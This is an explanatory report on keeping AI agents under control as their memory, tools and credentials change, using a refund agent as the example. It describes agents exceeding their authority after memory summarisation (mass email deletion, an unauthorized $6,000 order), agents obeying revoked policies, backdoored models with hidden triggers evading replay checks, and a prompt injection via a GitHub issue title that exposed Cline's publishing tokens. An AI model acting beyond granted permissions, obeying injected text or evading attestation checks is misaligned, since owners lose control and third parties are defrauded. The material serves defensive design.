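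A better record can solve part of the problem. In a draft submitted to the IETF, Sato proposes scoring agents using only a signed log of events that nobody can alter unnoticed. The score leads to a recommendation, and a person decides whether to change the agent's authority. This would stop an agent from inventing a good history, but a fraudster could still help the agent build a real one.

Agents should also lose authority that they don't use. Evidence accumulates, so an agent tends to keep any permission it earns, and its active authority drifts up to the ceiling. Zhang and Zhang suggest removing any permission that an agent hasn't used for a certain number of steps. This reduces the damage from ordinary mistakes but not the worst-case damage, because an attacker could get the agent to earn the permission again.

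### Should a new memory void an approval?

Researchers disagree about whether an agent with new memories is still the agent its owner approved. In Zhou's scheme, an agent's memories and preferences don't affect its credentials. *Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift* (Qin, Luan et al., 2026) defends a similar position for robots in places such as hospitals, where audits and contracts refer to a certified version. If learning changed that version, the robot would need a new certificate each time it learned something.

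Their solution keeps the robot's manifest separate from what it learns. The robot records events in an append-only log, and a fixed procedure turns them into facts, such as the force needed to grip a glass cup. The planner can read these facts but can't edit them, and a reviewer can trace each one to the events behind it. In synthetic tests, the manifest's hash never changed, and the robot made 79.8% fewer unproductive attempts than a statistical baseline. The result also shows the difficulty, since the robot's behaviour changed a great deal while its certificate stayed the same. That is welcome when the robot has learned how to hold a cup, but much less so when a refund agent has learned to grant refunds more freely.

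*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) shows that ordinary memory can create permissions that nobody gave. It cites an email agent that lost its owner's instruction to confirm before acting when its harness condensed the conversation. The agent then deleted more than 200 messages it was only supposed to review.

In one set of experiments, one model read an organisation's history in stages and updated a memory, and a second model acted on that memory without seeing the history. In one case, a manager lets a buyer spend up to $6,000 on lunches and coffee from a caterer, then restricts this to lunches. Later, a purchasing record that carries no authority lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The first model adds reception refreshments to the permission, and the second places a $6,000 order for them.

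The tests used seven models as writers and two as actors, on purchasing, cybersecurity and finance tasks with no attacker involved. At worst, the memory wrongly permitted 45.4% of unauthorized requests, and when it did, the acting model went ahead in 99.0% of trials. When the writer updated structured records step by step, agents carried out 27.7% of unauthorized requests on average, compared with 0.8% when the writer had the whole history at once.

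Rebuilding the memory from the full history after every three stages cut the figure to 4.3%, but used up to three times as much input text. Timing also mattered in a small test on purchasing, where agents carried out 2.5% of unauthorized requests when the rebuild came after the last misleading statement, and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed it. Telling the writer to record only permissions from an authorized approver halved the average, but nearly doubled the rate on the cybersecurity tasks, where agents also refused more legitimate requests.

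*The Cognitive Continuity Test* (2026) takes a middle position. It counts memory as part of an agent's state but allows the agent to learn and forget where a declared contract permits. It also warns that a reliable record of where a memory came from doesn't prove that the memory is true.

The strongest evidence against ignoring memory comes from Cerruti and colleagues' experiments, in which memory was the acting models' only record of their permissions. A gateway with its own copy of the purchasing rule could have refused the $6,000 order whatever the memory contained, provided it could reliably tell lunches from refreshments. The shop should therefore keep every limit in the policy and treat anything in the agent's memory about permissions as a possible mistake.

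The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that narrowing an agent's permissions doesn't help if a poisoned memory leads it to choose a permitted tool at the wrong time. Only 72 of the 435 works the survey covers deal with authority.

Zhang and Zhang would ask whether the changed memory can influence a protected action, but this test is hard to apply because almost any note could influence a refund. A practical version would let the agent save facts about a particular customer or order freely, and require a person to read any general rule before the agent acts on it. The agent would then keep its approval after most new memories, and a sentence from one customer's email would be kept from determining everyone else's refunds.

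### Tools that change on someone else's server

An agent's reach can grow even when its owner changes nothing and its memory stays the same. Suppose the refund agent uses a tracking tool on a delivery company's server, and the shop's policy permits that tool by name.

1. The delivery company adds an optional input to the tool, a new address for the parcel.
2. The agent's harness downloads the current tool definitions when it next connects, and the model reads them.
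3. A customer asks the agent to send a parcel elsewhere, and the model fills in the new input.
4. The gateway finds the tool's name on its list and lets the call through.

The agent can now redirect parcels, the capability the owners meant to approve separately. No one at the shop has released anything, and the delivery company may have thought it was making an improvement.

The shop can prevent this by storing a hash of each approved tool definition and blocking any tool whose definition no longer matches. The policy can also list the inputs it accepts and refuse calls with any others. Neither measure helps if the company keeps the definition but changes the program behind it, for example so that looking up a parcel also extends its delivery date. Zhou's scheme hashes the source code of open-source tools, but it has the same gap for closed ones, where it can hash only the public description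 (name, version and interface).

Surapani and colleagues argue that a system should authorize each tool call when it happens, taking into account who delegated the task and where the content that prompted the call came from. This would catch a new tool, and perhaps a call prompted by a stranger's message. But checking a call can't reveal what a program on another company's server will do with it, which is how the theorem's second assumption fails. The shop has to limit the effect where it happens. It could give the tool an account that can only read tracking data, and ask the delivery company to require a separate confirmation for every change of address.

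### Withdrawing a capability while work is under way

In Zhang and Zhang's model, an owner can always take authority away, but the agent may already be using it. Suppose the shop discovers a fraud at noon and cuts the refund limit from $100 to $20. A $90 refund that the gateway approved at 11:59 is still waiting in a queue, and the program that sends payments treats everything in the queue as approved.

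Shajari prevents the use of outdated approvals with a version number called an authority epoch, which goes up by one whenever the agent's authority increases or decreases. Every approval carries the number that was current when the system issued it. In Shajari's example, an agent's order joins a queue under epoch 41, and new evidence then leads to a lower trading limit, which starts epoch 42. The last check before the order takes effect rejects it because its number is out of date. If the owner still wants to consider the order, the system must authorize it again from the beginning.

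This check has to happen at the point of payment, because a check at the gateway would come too early. A short gap remains between the final check and the payment unless the payment service performs both as a single step, and Shajari's guarantee depends on its doing so. A second version number covers conditions that concern only one action, such as a supervisor withdrawing approval for a particular refund. One drawback is that any change to the agent's authority makes all its waiting approvals out of date. If the shop narrowed only the agent's permission to send email, every queued refund would presumably need approval again.

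An agent may be halfway through a task when its old approvals are rejected. If it has paid a refund but not yet marked the order as refunded, stopping it at once could lead somebody to pay the customer twice. The owners should decide beforehand which steps an interrupted agent may still complete. A reasonable rule would let it record what has happened, block it from paying money or contacting customers, and pass the rest of the task to an employee.

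The agent may also keep following a rule that has been withdrawn. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five memory systems an old policy and its replacement, then had nine models make decisions using what the systems returned. For example, one old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release, and the new one forbade it. None of the five systems enforced the withdrawal in every case. Two returned both policies, though one did so only after the researchers changed a setting. These two systems ranked the old policy above the new one in every scenario, and agents using them took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials.

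The gateway would still block a $90 payment by the refund agent, but the agent might already have promised the money to the customer. Shen and colleagues built a guard that checks each memory as the agent retrieves it and holds back any that the system has marked as withdrawn or that conflict with a newer one. The guard can't catch a withdrawn policy if the memory system hides the mark and the old and new policies don't clearly contradict each other. The shop should therefore find and delete the old limit in the agent's memory on the day it changes the policy.

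## How can an agent prove what it is after a change?

The shop's payment provider can't see the shop's gates, tests or grants, so it has to rely on attestation to learn what agent is making a request. The shop must produce new evidence after each change, because the old evidence describes the agent as it was before.

### Evidence, reference values and results

In the IETF architecture, the machine that runs the refund agent is the attester and the payment service is the relying party, with a verifier between them. The verifier could belong to the shop's security team, the payment company or an outside firm. A check has four steps.

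1. A measuring component on the agent's machine hashes the parts of the agent, such as its program, tools and instructions, and signs the hashes. The signed report is the evidence.
2. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with its reference values, which are the hashes that an approved version should have.
3. The verifier signs a result, which can be a plain yes or no or a longer description of the agent.
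4. The payment service applies its own rules to the result. It might pay refunds for an approved version and refuse every request from an unknown one.

An agent shouldn't measure itself, because an attacker who controlled it could make it keep reporting the approved hash. The IETF architecture therefore separates the environment that measures from the environment it measures, and assumes the two are isolated well enough that software can't forge evidence about itself.

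The measuring component must also be measured. Computers usually do this in layers as they start, with each layer measuring the next before starting it. Code in read-only memory measures the program that loads the operating system, that program measures the operating system's core, and the core could then measure the agent's harness. Nothing measures the first layer, so the verifier relies on someone else, typically the manufacturer, to vouch for it.

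The result can reach the payment service in two ways. In the passport model, the agent's machine gets a signed result from the verifier and shows it to the payment service. In the background-check model, the machine sends its evidence to the payment service, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the result. In the IETF draft *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation*, Mihalcea (2026) considers background checks essential where the result must be as fresh as possible. Passports work better for large numbers of requests, or when the payment service can't reach the verifier. A background check also reveals to the verifier which businesses are dealing with each other, and when.

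Anyone who can edit the list of reference values can approve any agent. The shop should therefore protect that list at least as carefully as its refund policy, and the developer who builds a new version shouldn't be the person who adds its hash.

### Why evidence needs a nonce

A valid signature doesn't show when it was made. An attacker could save a copy of the evidence from the approved agent, alter the agent, and send the saved copy whenever a verifier asked for evidence. To prevent this, the verifier sends a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses only once, and the attester must include it in the signed evidence. Because the attester could not have known the nonce in advance, it must have signed the evidence after the verifier sent the nonce.

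This works only if the verifier compares the number it receives with the one it sent. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) reports a gap in this check in the reference code of an open-source project that builds verifiers.

A nonce shows that a signature is recent, but the signed measurements may be much older. The IETF architecture describes a device that measures itself when it starts, stores the values, and signs them only once it has a network connection and a nonce. If the shop's machine did the same, it could sign a fresh nonce today together with measurements it took before anyone installed the address tool. The machine has to measure itself again after a change, and a new signature alone doesn't guarantee that it did.

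Signed timestamps are an alternative to nonces, but they need a clock that the verifier can trust, and many protected environments don't have one. A third method broadcasts a new identifier to everyone at regular intervals. The verifier then doesn't have to store a nonce for each machine, but an attacker who delays the broadcasts can make old evidence look current. None of these methods can prove that an agent is still unchanged, because it can change a moment after its machine signs the evidence.

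### What protected hardware adds

The reliability of the evidence depends on how well the signing key is protected. If the measuring component is an ordinary process on the shop's server, an attacker with administrator access could copy the key and sign whatever hashes would pass verification. A trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, makes this much harder because only the software inside it can use the key. Specialised chips also resist physical attacks, such as opening the chip to read its contents.

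According to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), current hardware can attest a whole virtual machine, including the agent's program, the model's weights and the context it runs in. But knowing that an agent runs on verified hardware isn't enough to govern it, because that doesn't show what the agent can do. Zhou similarly objects that an agent inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) can still pick up a new tool without anyone noticing.

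The refund agent probably calls a model on the supplier's servers, and Zhou notes that most such services don't offer the necessary hardware. The shop could then attest its own harness, but for the model it would have only a version name and the supplier's word.

### Re-attesting the refund agent

Suppose the tool for changing delivery addresses has passed its tests, and the payment service releases its token only to an attested agent. The change would go through these steps.

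1. A developer adds the tool to the new version. The manifest now has one more entry, so its hash changes.
2. The agent's certificate, a signed document that ties its public key to the old hash, no longer matches. If somebody started the new version now, it would get no payment token.
3. A reviewer compares the two manifests, confirms that the address tool is the only difference, and approves the new one.
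4. The person in charge of the verifier adds the new hash to the reference values and stores the old hash for a possible rollback.
5. The shop's certificate authority, the service that signs its certificates, issues a certificate containing the new hash.
6. The new version starts. The verifier sends a nonce, and the measuring component signs it together with fresh measurements.
7. The verifier confirms that the signature, nonce and hash are correct, and the service that holds the keys releases the payment token.

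The safety of the process depends on the last step, because a certificate that no longer matches is only a warning unless some system withholds something the agent needs. The IETF architecture describes a similar case, in which a manufacturer ships an encrypted model and releases the decryption key only after a device passes attestation. The old version may still hold a copy of the earlier token, so the shop also has to replace the keys.

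If the shop adds the reference values too late, the verifier rejects a good agent and refunds stop until somebody fixes the list. If it adds them before the review, an unapproved agent can get the token.

NVIDIA's *Lifecycle and Change Control*, part of its guidance on running AI in protected environments, lists the control that each kind of change requires.

| Change | What it affects | Required control |
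|---|---|---|
| Firmware, drivers or the software that hosts virtual machines | The evidence, the level of support, or the protection on the graphics processor | Check the new versions against the supported combinations, and update reference values before releasing production keys |
| The virtual machine's image, boot software, attestation program or services | The measured state | Take new measurements, approve the policy change, and keep the old values for rollback |
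| The model file or its key | The model's hash, the key's identifier or the rule for releasing it | Register the new model's details, and retire old keys under the model provider's policy |
| The verifier or the systems that store and release keys | How these systems check evidence or release keys | Run tests that should pass and tests that should fail, and check the audit log |
| Emergency shutdown | The release of keys, which stops | Document who has the authority, keep an audit record, and have a recovery procedure |

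The address tool is closest to the second row. If it goes wrong and the shop returns to the old version, that version will produce the old hash. A verifier that has discarded the old value would reject it, leaving the shop with a faulty new agent and an old one that can't get its keys. But if the verifier accepted every past version, an attacker could start one with a flaw the shop had since fixed. It would be safer to store old values and accept one again only when somebody approves a rollback.

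The shop should also send the verifier an altered manifest and an old nonce, and confirm that it rejects both. These tests matter as much as the others, because a verifier that accepts everything will pass every test with a good agent. The table has no row for an agent's tools, instructions or policies, which probably change more often than anything it lists, so the shop would have to write those rows itself.

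### Certificates tied to capabilities

An ordinary certificate ties a name to a public key, and it stays valid however much the agent behind it changes. Zhou extends the standard certificate format so that each certificate also names the model and its version, limits what the agent may pass on to sub-agents, and contains a hash of the agent's tools:

H = SHA-256(ordered list of tool name, version, code hash and permissions)

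SHA-256 is a standard hash function. Hashing the tools in a fixed order ensures that the same tools always produce the same hash. While the agent runs, the system recomputes the hash H from the agent's current tools and grants access only if it matches the one in the certificate. Adding or removing a tool, or changing a tool's code, breaks the match.

When the agent asks for a credential, such as the payment token, the verifier works through four phases and refuses at the first failure.

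1. **Chain integrity:** The certificates lead back to a trusted root, such as the shop's owners, with a valid signature at every step. No certificate allows more than the one above it.
2. **Capability binding:** The hash of the current tools matches the certificate.
3. **Trust limits:** The credential is no more sensitive than the agent's certificate allows.
4. **Revocation:** Nobody has cancelled the certificate.

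Checking the chain of signatures takes about 97 microseconds, and hashing ten tools takes about five more. Adding an entry to a tamper-evident log brings the total to roughly 0.6 milliseconds per tool call. The call itself usually takes 50 to 500 milliseconds, so the shop would not notice the delay.

Zhou tested the scheme on a team of five agents that did research tasks using Anthropic's models. It caught all seven staged attacks, including a new tool, altered tool code, a swapped model, a sub-agent without a valid certificate and a tampered log, and raised no false alarms in 90 clean runs. In automated tests, its algorithms rejected nine more attacks. The scheme did not block three others that used malicious content, but investigators could trace two of them afterwards from the log, and replaying the agent's work exposed the third. Zhou also reports that three alternatives, including a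 standard login protocol and a standard logging system, detected none of the seven staged attacks. This is unsurprising, because those systems don't check an agent's tools and Zhou designed the scheme to stop these attacks.

The scheme has gaps that matter to the shop. The certificate covers the model, the tools and their permissions but not the agent's instructions, so edits like the ones to Grok's system prompt would not change the hash. One version uses a more elaborate signature that lets an agent prove facts about its tools without revealing the whole list, which would help a shop that didn't want the payment company to see its suppliers. But in that version the agent computes its own hash, so an attacker who controlled the agent could presumably feed in the approved list. Zhou leaves protected hardware, the usual remedy, to future work.

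Certifying every change may take up more of people's time than computing time. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools and weekly updates would need about 520 certificate operations a year, and considers this negligible because each one takes under 100 microseconds. But every change to a tool also needs a new authorisation, and ten approvals a week is enough to make a reviewer careless. Zhou suggests that a certificate could cover a range of versions instead. That would reduce the reviewer's work, but nobody would review updates within the range.

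### What a matching hash leaves open

A matching hash shows that the agent has the approved configuration, but that configuration may be bad. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o would have passed attestation, because it was the model OpenAI had decided to release. An agent's hash also stays the same when it grants refunds to anyone with a sad story.

The certificate would also still match if a delivery company rewrote its closed tracking program behind the same public description. To fill this gap, *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) proposes that a tool's operator sign a manifest for each version, listing the program's hash, its settings, its feature switches, and the versions of other services it depends on. A changed program would then need a new manifest, and the shop's gateway could refuse the tool until somebody had reviewed it. But the operator decides what to list and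 could omit an important setting, by accident or on purpose. The paper suggests tracing which settings the program reads, to help auditors find omissions. It expects operators to be able to review the full list for services with a limited number of settings and dependencies, which may be more realistic for a parcel tracker than for a large model provider.

### Checking behaviour by replay

Zhou addresses the problem of closed tools by checking behaviour as well as configuration. A verifier reruns the declared model on an input the agent received earlier and compares the new output with the recorded one. A changed program or a swapped model should produce different output. This check can also reveal an agent that has a valid certificate but doesn't behave as declared. In one of the seven staged attacks, an agent whose certificate listed the right model and tools returned text that an attacker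 had written, and only the replay exposed it.

A series of successful replays limits how far a substitute model can stray. Let p be the share of requests on which the substitute's output would fail the comparison. If the verifier picks n requests at random, the chance that they all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest plausible p is the one that reduces this chance to a small number α:

(1 − p)ⁿ = α, so p = 1 − α^(1/n)

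Zhou writes the bound as ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the significance level. With α = 0.05, the bound holds with 95% confidence. For 100 replays:

ε ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 1 − 0.9705 ≈ 0.0295

After 100 successful replays, the shop could be 95% confident that the model diverges on no more than about 3% of requests. Zhou's examples use 99% confidence (α = 0.01), which gives a higher bound for the same number of replays.

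| Replays passed | Bound at 95% confidence | Bound at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 36.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.15% |

For a shop with 400 refund requests a day, 3% is about 12 requests, and a fraudster may need only one. The bound also assumes that the replayed requests resemble the ones that matter. A model that misbehaves only when a request contains a secret phrase could pass thousands of replays that don't include it.

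The experimental results are better than this worst case. Zhou trained hidden triggers into three small open models, and ten replays exposed the altered versions about 99% of the time. The training had also changed the models' ordinary answers, so the test didn't need to include the trigger. Zhou expects a more careful attacker could make the changes harder to detect.

A bigger practical difficulty is that even an unchanged model doesn't always give the same answer twice. Zhou sent 100 prompts to nine models ten times each, with the settings that make output most repeatable, and compared the answers character by character. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.987 out of 1 for similarity to its own earlier answers, GPT-4.1 scored 0.617 and Kimi K2.5 only 0.169. Any threshold strict enough to catch a substitute would therefore reject many genuine answers from some models.

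Zhou sets the similarity threshold at 0.98 for code and 0.10 for prose. The average similarity between models from different companies is 0.114, which is above the prose threshold, although the paper describes it as well below, so another company's model could often pass. Even at 0.146, the best single threshold Zhou found for this measure, the rates of missed substitutes and false alarms add up to about 43% per comparison. Combining four measures of similarity, as Zhou recommends, should help, but the bound requires every replay to pass. An honest agent that failed 1% of comparisons would pass 100 in a row only about 37% of the time.

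Replay works even less well for the refund agent's tools than for its model. Running a payment again would pay the customer twice, and a tracking query returns a different result once the parcel has moved. The shop could replay against a test copy of the tool, but the supplier may have changed only the live one. So Zhou's reply is reasonable for a swapped model but weak for a remote service that changes while its description stays the same.

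Zhou proves that if one agent in a chain can't be checked by replay, nobody can verify the work of any later agent back to the original request. If the shop's fraud-checking agent used a model whose answers can't be reproduced, a replay could show that the refund agent responded properly to the fraud report, but not that the report was genuine. Replaying everything would also at least double the computation, so in practice a verifier checks a sample.

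For agents on scientific supercomputers, *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) instead attests whether the actions the system observes fit the job the agent has permission to do. For the shop, this might mean evidence that the agent had changed addresses only for customers who had asked, which no single comparison of hashes could establish.

### Checks at the start of a task and during it

Even a perfect measurement of an agent goes out of date once the agent changes. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes that an organisation register each agent with its purpose, owner, risk level and a hash of its definition. At the start of every task, a policy engine recomputes the hash and blocks the task if the hash has changed. Revising a prompt or adding a tool means registering the agent again, which retires the old version. Kaptein and colleagues work for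 a company building such an engine, and they present no experiments.

A check at the start of a task doesn't detect later changes. Kaptein and colleagues have seen tasks ranging from a handful of steps to thousands, and an agent that gains a tool at the third step would keep it until the task ends. This may be acceptable in a ten-minute refund conversation, but the check would be nearly useless for an agent that treats a month of monitoring as one task. Agents that can run code may also bypass the engine, which Kaptein and colleagues list as an open problem.

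*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across organisations, has a similar limit. Its prototype compares the model, the tools and a hash of the system prompt with approved values just before the model runs, but only once, when a request first enters the system. This check would catch an edited prompt, which Zhou's certificate would miss. But the prototype is a simulation that runs the comparison inside a single process, without signed reports, so it doesn't show how an outside company could check the result.

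An IETF working group is dealing with changes that happen while two systems are connected. Web services usually communicate over TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and a TLS connection can stay open for a long time. Jiang and Wang (2025) pointed out in *Dynamic Attestation for AI Agent Communication* that an agent's model, tools and policies may change in the meantime, so the other side could authorise a sensitive action based on outdated assumptions about the agent. Their draft expired in May 2026, but the working group took up the use case in its own document, which Mihalcea edits. The group's list of documents, IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, dates the latest version to 15 September 2026.

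Under the July version of the document, the agent's side must present fresh evidence of everything that currently affects the agent's behaviour, including its enabled capabilities, policy and permissions, before high-impact actions such as payments. It should also be able to do so over the existing connection. For the shop, the payment service might ask for new evidence before any refund above $100 and accept evidence from the last few minutes for smaller ones.

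The evidence must also be tied to that connection. Otherwise an attacker could get genuine evidence from the shop's approved agent, then use a different machine to present it and request payments. Mihalcea cites a vulnerability recorded in 2026 as an example of what can happen without this link.

The working group's document describes goals and leaves the method to others. *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for two parties to exchange evidence after opening a connection, using an existing TLS feature for proving identity again. All of these documents are drafts.

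Mihalcea acknowledges that the drafts fall short of the ideal, in which the payment service could confirm that each change to the agent followed a policy it accepts. No current system is known to guarantee this. Frequent checks shorten the time a malicious change could go unnoticed, but they cannot reduce it to zero. They also make refunds depend on the verifier. Kaptein and colleagues argue that an agent should stop if its policy engine fails and the organisation has a legal duty to control the agent. The shop would likewise have to decide whether to stop its agent whenever its verifier was down.

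These schemes measure different things at different times, so an agent could pass one and fail another.

| Scheme | What it measures | When it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou | Model name and version, tools and permissions | Whenever the agent asks for a credential |
| Kaptein and colleagues | The agent's registered definition, including prompts and tools | At the start of each task |
| *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* | Model, tools and system prompt | Once, when a request enters the system |
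| Jiang and Wang | Platform, model, tools, policies and a record of the agent's context | Before a high-impact action |

### Proving that a change to memory was legitimate

A single approved hash works badly for an agent's memory, which changes with almost every conversation. *The Cognitive Continuity Test* instead checks the individual edit to prove that it followed the rules. Whether a new memory should void an approval is a separate dispute.

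Its main theoretical result explains why the verifier can't just inspect the memory afterwards. Suppose the refund agent's memory now includes the note "Customer 4471 doesn't need to send photos of damage". A supervisor might have added it, or the customer might have persuaded the agent to add it. The memory is identical in both cases, so no test of the memory alone can distinguish them. The verifier needs a record of who proposed the change and on what evidence.

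Each change comes with a signed record containing the hash of the memory before the change, the list of edits, the signatures of whoever authorised them, the sources the edits rely on, and a receipt from the storage system that covers the hashes before and after. The verifier applies the edits to the old memory to confirm that they produce the new one, then runs eight checks.

| Check | What the verifier looks for |
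|---|---|
| Lineage | The change starts from the agent's actual previous state |
| Authority | Whoever proposed each edit was entitled to make it |
| Provenance | The sources behind the edit exist and match their recorded hashes |
| History | No past event has disappeared or changed without a record |
| Time | Nobody has backdated an event or a piece of knowledge |
| Beliefs | Evidence supports each new belief specifically |
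| Relationships | Recorded interactions justify any increase in trust |
| Norms | Protected rules remain as they were |

There are three possible verdicts. A contradiction, such as a signature from someone without authority, makes the change invalid. If nothing contradicts the change but required evidence is missing, the change is indeterminate and has to wait. Only a change that passes every check can take effect. If the shop required a manager's signature for general rules, a note that late parcels always deserve a refund would stay indeterminate until a manager signed it.

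The verifier gave the expected verdict on all 576 standard test cases. A simpler test that compared the old and new memories for similarity accepted 60% of the invalid changes and rejected 21% of the legitimate ones. A test that checked only whether the new memory descended properly from the old one accepted 80% of the invalid changes. But a program generated all the cases and their expected verdicts from the same set of rules, so the perfect score mainly shows that the verifier follows its specification. The verifier took about 6 milliseconds to check a small change and about 420 milliseconds for one configuration with 1,024 stored records of each kind.

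The test did not involve a real agent or a real change of model. The state it covers does not include the model's weights, so the refund agent could move to a new model and interpret the same notes differently while every record stayed valid. The verifier also needs structured edits, with each belief and its evidence labelled, but the refund agent writes its notes in ordinary sentences. Something, probably another language model, would have to translate them, and its mistakes would enter the record with valid signatures.

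## How are keys replaced without leaving an old one usable?

After the refund agent's new version passes attestation and receives a payment token, the old version may still hold a copy of the previous token, and so may a backup, a log file or a thief. Key rotation means issuing a new credential and making the old one useless. Owners are more likely to fail at the second part, because an old key that still works causes no trouble until somebody misuses it, whereas a new key that doesn't work stops refunds and somebody notices within minutes.

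### Planned rotation

When nobody suspects a theft, the shop can replace the payment token without interrupting refunds by letting both tokens work for a short time.

1. The payment service issues a new token with the same permissions as the old one, or fewer.
2. The shop gives the new token to everything that uses the old one. That may include more than the agent, such as a nightly script that checks refunds against the accounts.
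3. Staff watch the payment service's log until requests with the old token stop. They should wait long enough to cover the least frequent job, which may run only once a month.
4. The shop revokes the old token.
5. Somebody sends a harmless request with the old token, such as a balance query, and confirms that the payment service refuses it.

If an unrecognised program uses the old token, it could be a forgotten script or belong to a thief, and the shop should find out which before continuing. The shop has to keep one copy of the old token for the last step and destroy it afterwards.

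Keys that sign other credentials need a different kind of overlap. Suppose the shop runs a service that signs one-hour tokens with a private key, and other systems check them with the matching public key. *JWT Deep Dive*, a study handbook on signed tokens, advises publishing the new public key before signing anything with the new private key, so that other systems can check the new tokens when they arrive. After the switch, the old public key should stay available for at least the longest lifetime of any token. If the service signs its last token with the old key at noon, the shop can withdraw the old public key at 1 p.m.

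The old private key has no further use once the service stops signing with it. In Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, Galluzzo of NIST advises companies to fully invalidate and destroy such keys when they rotate them out.

### An identity that outlasts its keys

If other systems recognise the agent only by its key, every rotation turns it into a stranger. The payment service has to transfer its rules and spending records to the new key, which gives everyone a reason to put rotation off. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, a design for trust between agents of different organisations, separate a lasting identity from short-lived credentials. Each agent has an identity card signed by a registry that all parties trust:

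card = Sign(identifier ‖ public key ‖ S)

The symbol ‖ means the items are joined end to end, and S is the largest set of permissions the agent may ever use. The registry issues the card only after checking who developed the agent, what code it runs, who operates it and where it runs.

To rotate the key, the system generates a new pair of keys, revokes the old card, issues a new card with the same four facts and ends all active sessions. An auditor can then see that the same refund agent made a payment in January and another in June, although it signed them with different keys. The agent's program never sees the private key. A separate component signs for it, so someone who deceives the agent can't copy the key, though they might get the agent to request a signature.

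The agent can also create cards for sub-agents. As in Zhou's scheme, a sub-agent's card can't carry more permissions than its parent's, and a verifier checks the whole chain. The card also can't expire later than its parent's, and it fails if anyone has revoked a link above it. If the shop revoked the refund agent's card, the fraud-checking sub-agent's card would also fail, along with any cards that sub-agent had created.

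This is a good way to shut down a compromised agent but could be awkward for routine rotation. Rotating a key revokes the old card, so by the same rules every sub-agent would presumably need a new card each time. Zou and colleagues describe no overlap between the old and new cards, and ending the sessions could interrupt a refund conversation.

The cascade also covers only credentials in the chain. If the refund agent had given its sub-agent a copy of an ordinary payment token, that token would keep working unless the payment service also checked the cards. A service that stored copies of cards instead of checking the registry every time could also accept a revoked card until its copy was updated. Zou and colleagues call their work a positioning paper and leave performance measurements and experience with live systems to later publications, so the paper does not show how quickly a revocation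 would reach every descendant.

### How long a stolen key stays useful

If a thief is equally likely to copy a key at any moment in its validity period, the key stays valid after the theft for half that period on average. That is 45 days for a 90-day key and 30 minutes for a one-hour token.

An owner who notices the theft can revoke the key earlier. If this takes a time D that is shorter than L, the thief can use the key on average for:

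D − D²/(2L)

For a 90-day key that the owner revokes a week after the theft, this is 7 − 49/180, or about 6.7 days.

| Lifetime of the key | Average use if nobody notices | Average use if the owner revokes it after a week |
|---|---|---|
| No expiry | No limit | 7 days |
| 90 days | 45 days | 6.7 days |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |

How long the 90-day key stays usable depends far more on how quickly the owner revokes it than on its expiry date, while the one-hour token is limited almost entirely by its expiry date. If the payment service checks a token's signature and expiry date but not whether it has been cancelled, a revoked token keeps working until it expires. IDPro, a professional association for people who manage digital identities, therefore treats the choice of lifetime as necessary for organisations that can't revoke tokens in real time.

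Replacing a 90-day key with a one-hour token reduces the money at risk proportionally less than it reduces the key's lifetime. The shop's gateway enforces the $2,000 daily limit, but a thief with the token can bypass the gateway. Even if the payment service also enforces the limit, a thief could take about $90,000 on average before a 90-day key expired, and could still take $2,000 in the first few minutes with a one-hour token. The lifetime falls to about one two-thousandth, but the loss falls only to about a forty-fifth.

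The average also assumes that a token is stolen at a random moment, but many thieves take it from the program that is using it, when it is nearly new. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages belonging to TanStack, a family of tools for building websites, in about six minutes. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-45321 Detail* (2026), the attacker took a token from the memory of TanStack's automated release job while the job was running. The token was part of OpenID Connect (OIDC), a system in which a release job proves its identity and gets short-lived permission to publish, so there is no permanent password to steal. The packages went out under TanStack's genuine identity, and a token that lasted only ten minutes would have been enough to publish them all.

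A short token lifetime also doesn't stop a thief who can keep asking for new tokens. If an attacker controls the machine that runs the refund agent, the machine will fetch a new token every hour and the attacker can use each one. Releasing keys only after attestation helps if the attacker has altered the agent's software, but not if the attacker is giving instructions to an unaltered agent. A stolen signing key is worse, because the thief can sign new tokens without asking anybody. Galluzzo warns that such tokens look legitimate, which makes the attack hard to detect.

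### Cline: the wrong token

Cline is a coding agent that people install as an editor extension or command-line program. In December 2025 its developers set up a second agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to sort the problem reports that users filed on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and this second agent could run shell commands.

Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found that an attacker could use a report's title to get Cline's publishing tokens. The title went straight into an AI agent's prompt, so an attacker could use it to tell the agent to install a package containing a hidden script. The script could plant files in temporary storage that the agent's job shared with Cline's nightly release job. When the release job loaded those files, the attacker's code could read the tokens that Cline used to publish on npm (the public registry for JavaScript packages)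 and in two stores for editor extensions. The tokens for the nightly test versions could also publish full releases.

According to *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026), Khan reported the vulnerability to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company. Nobody acted until Khan published the details on 9 February. Cline then removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens. According to *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the company's own account, Cline replaced the tokens for both extension stores correctly, but on npm somebody deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. The team checked its work on npm's page for managing the organisation's tokens, which didn't list the exposed token and showed no active ones.

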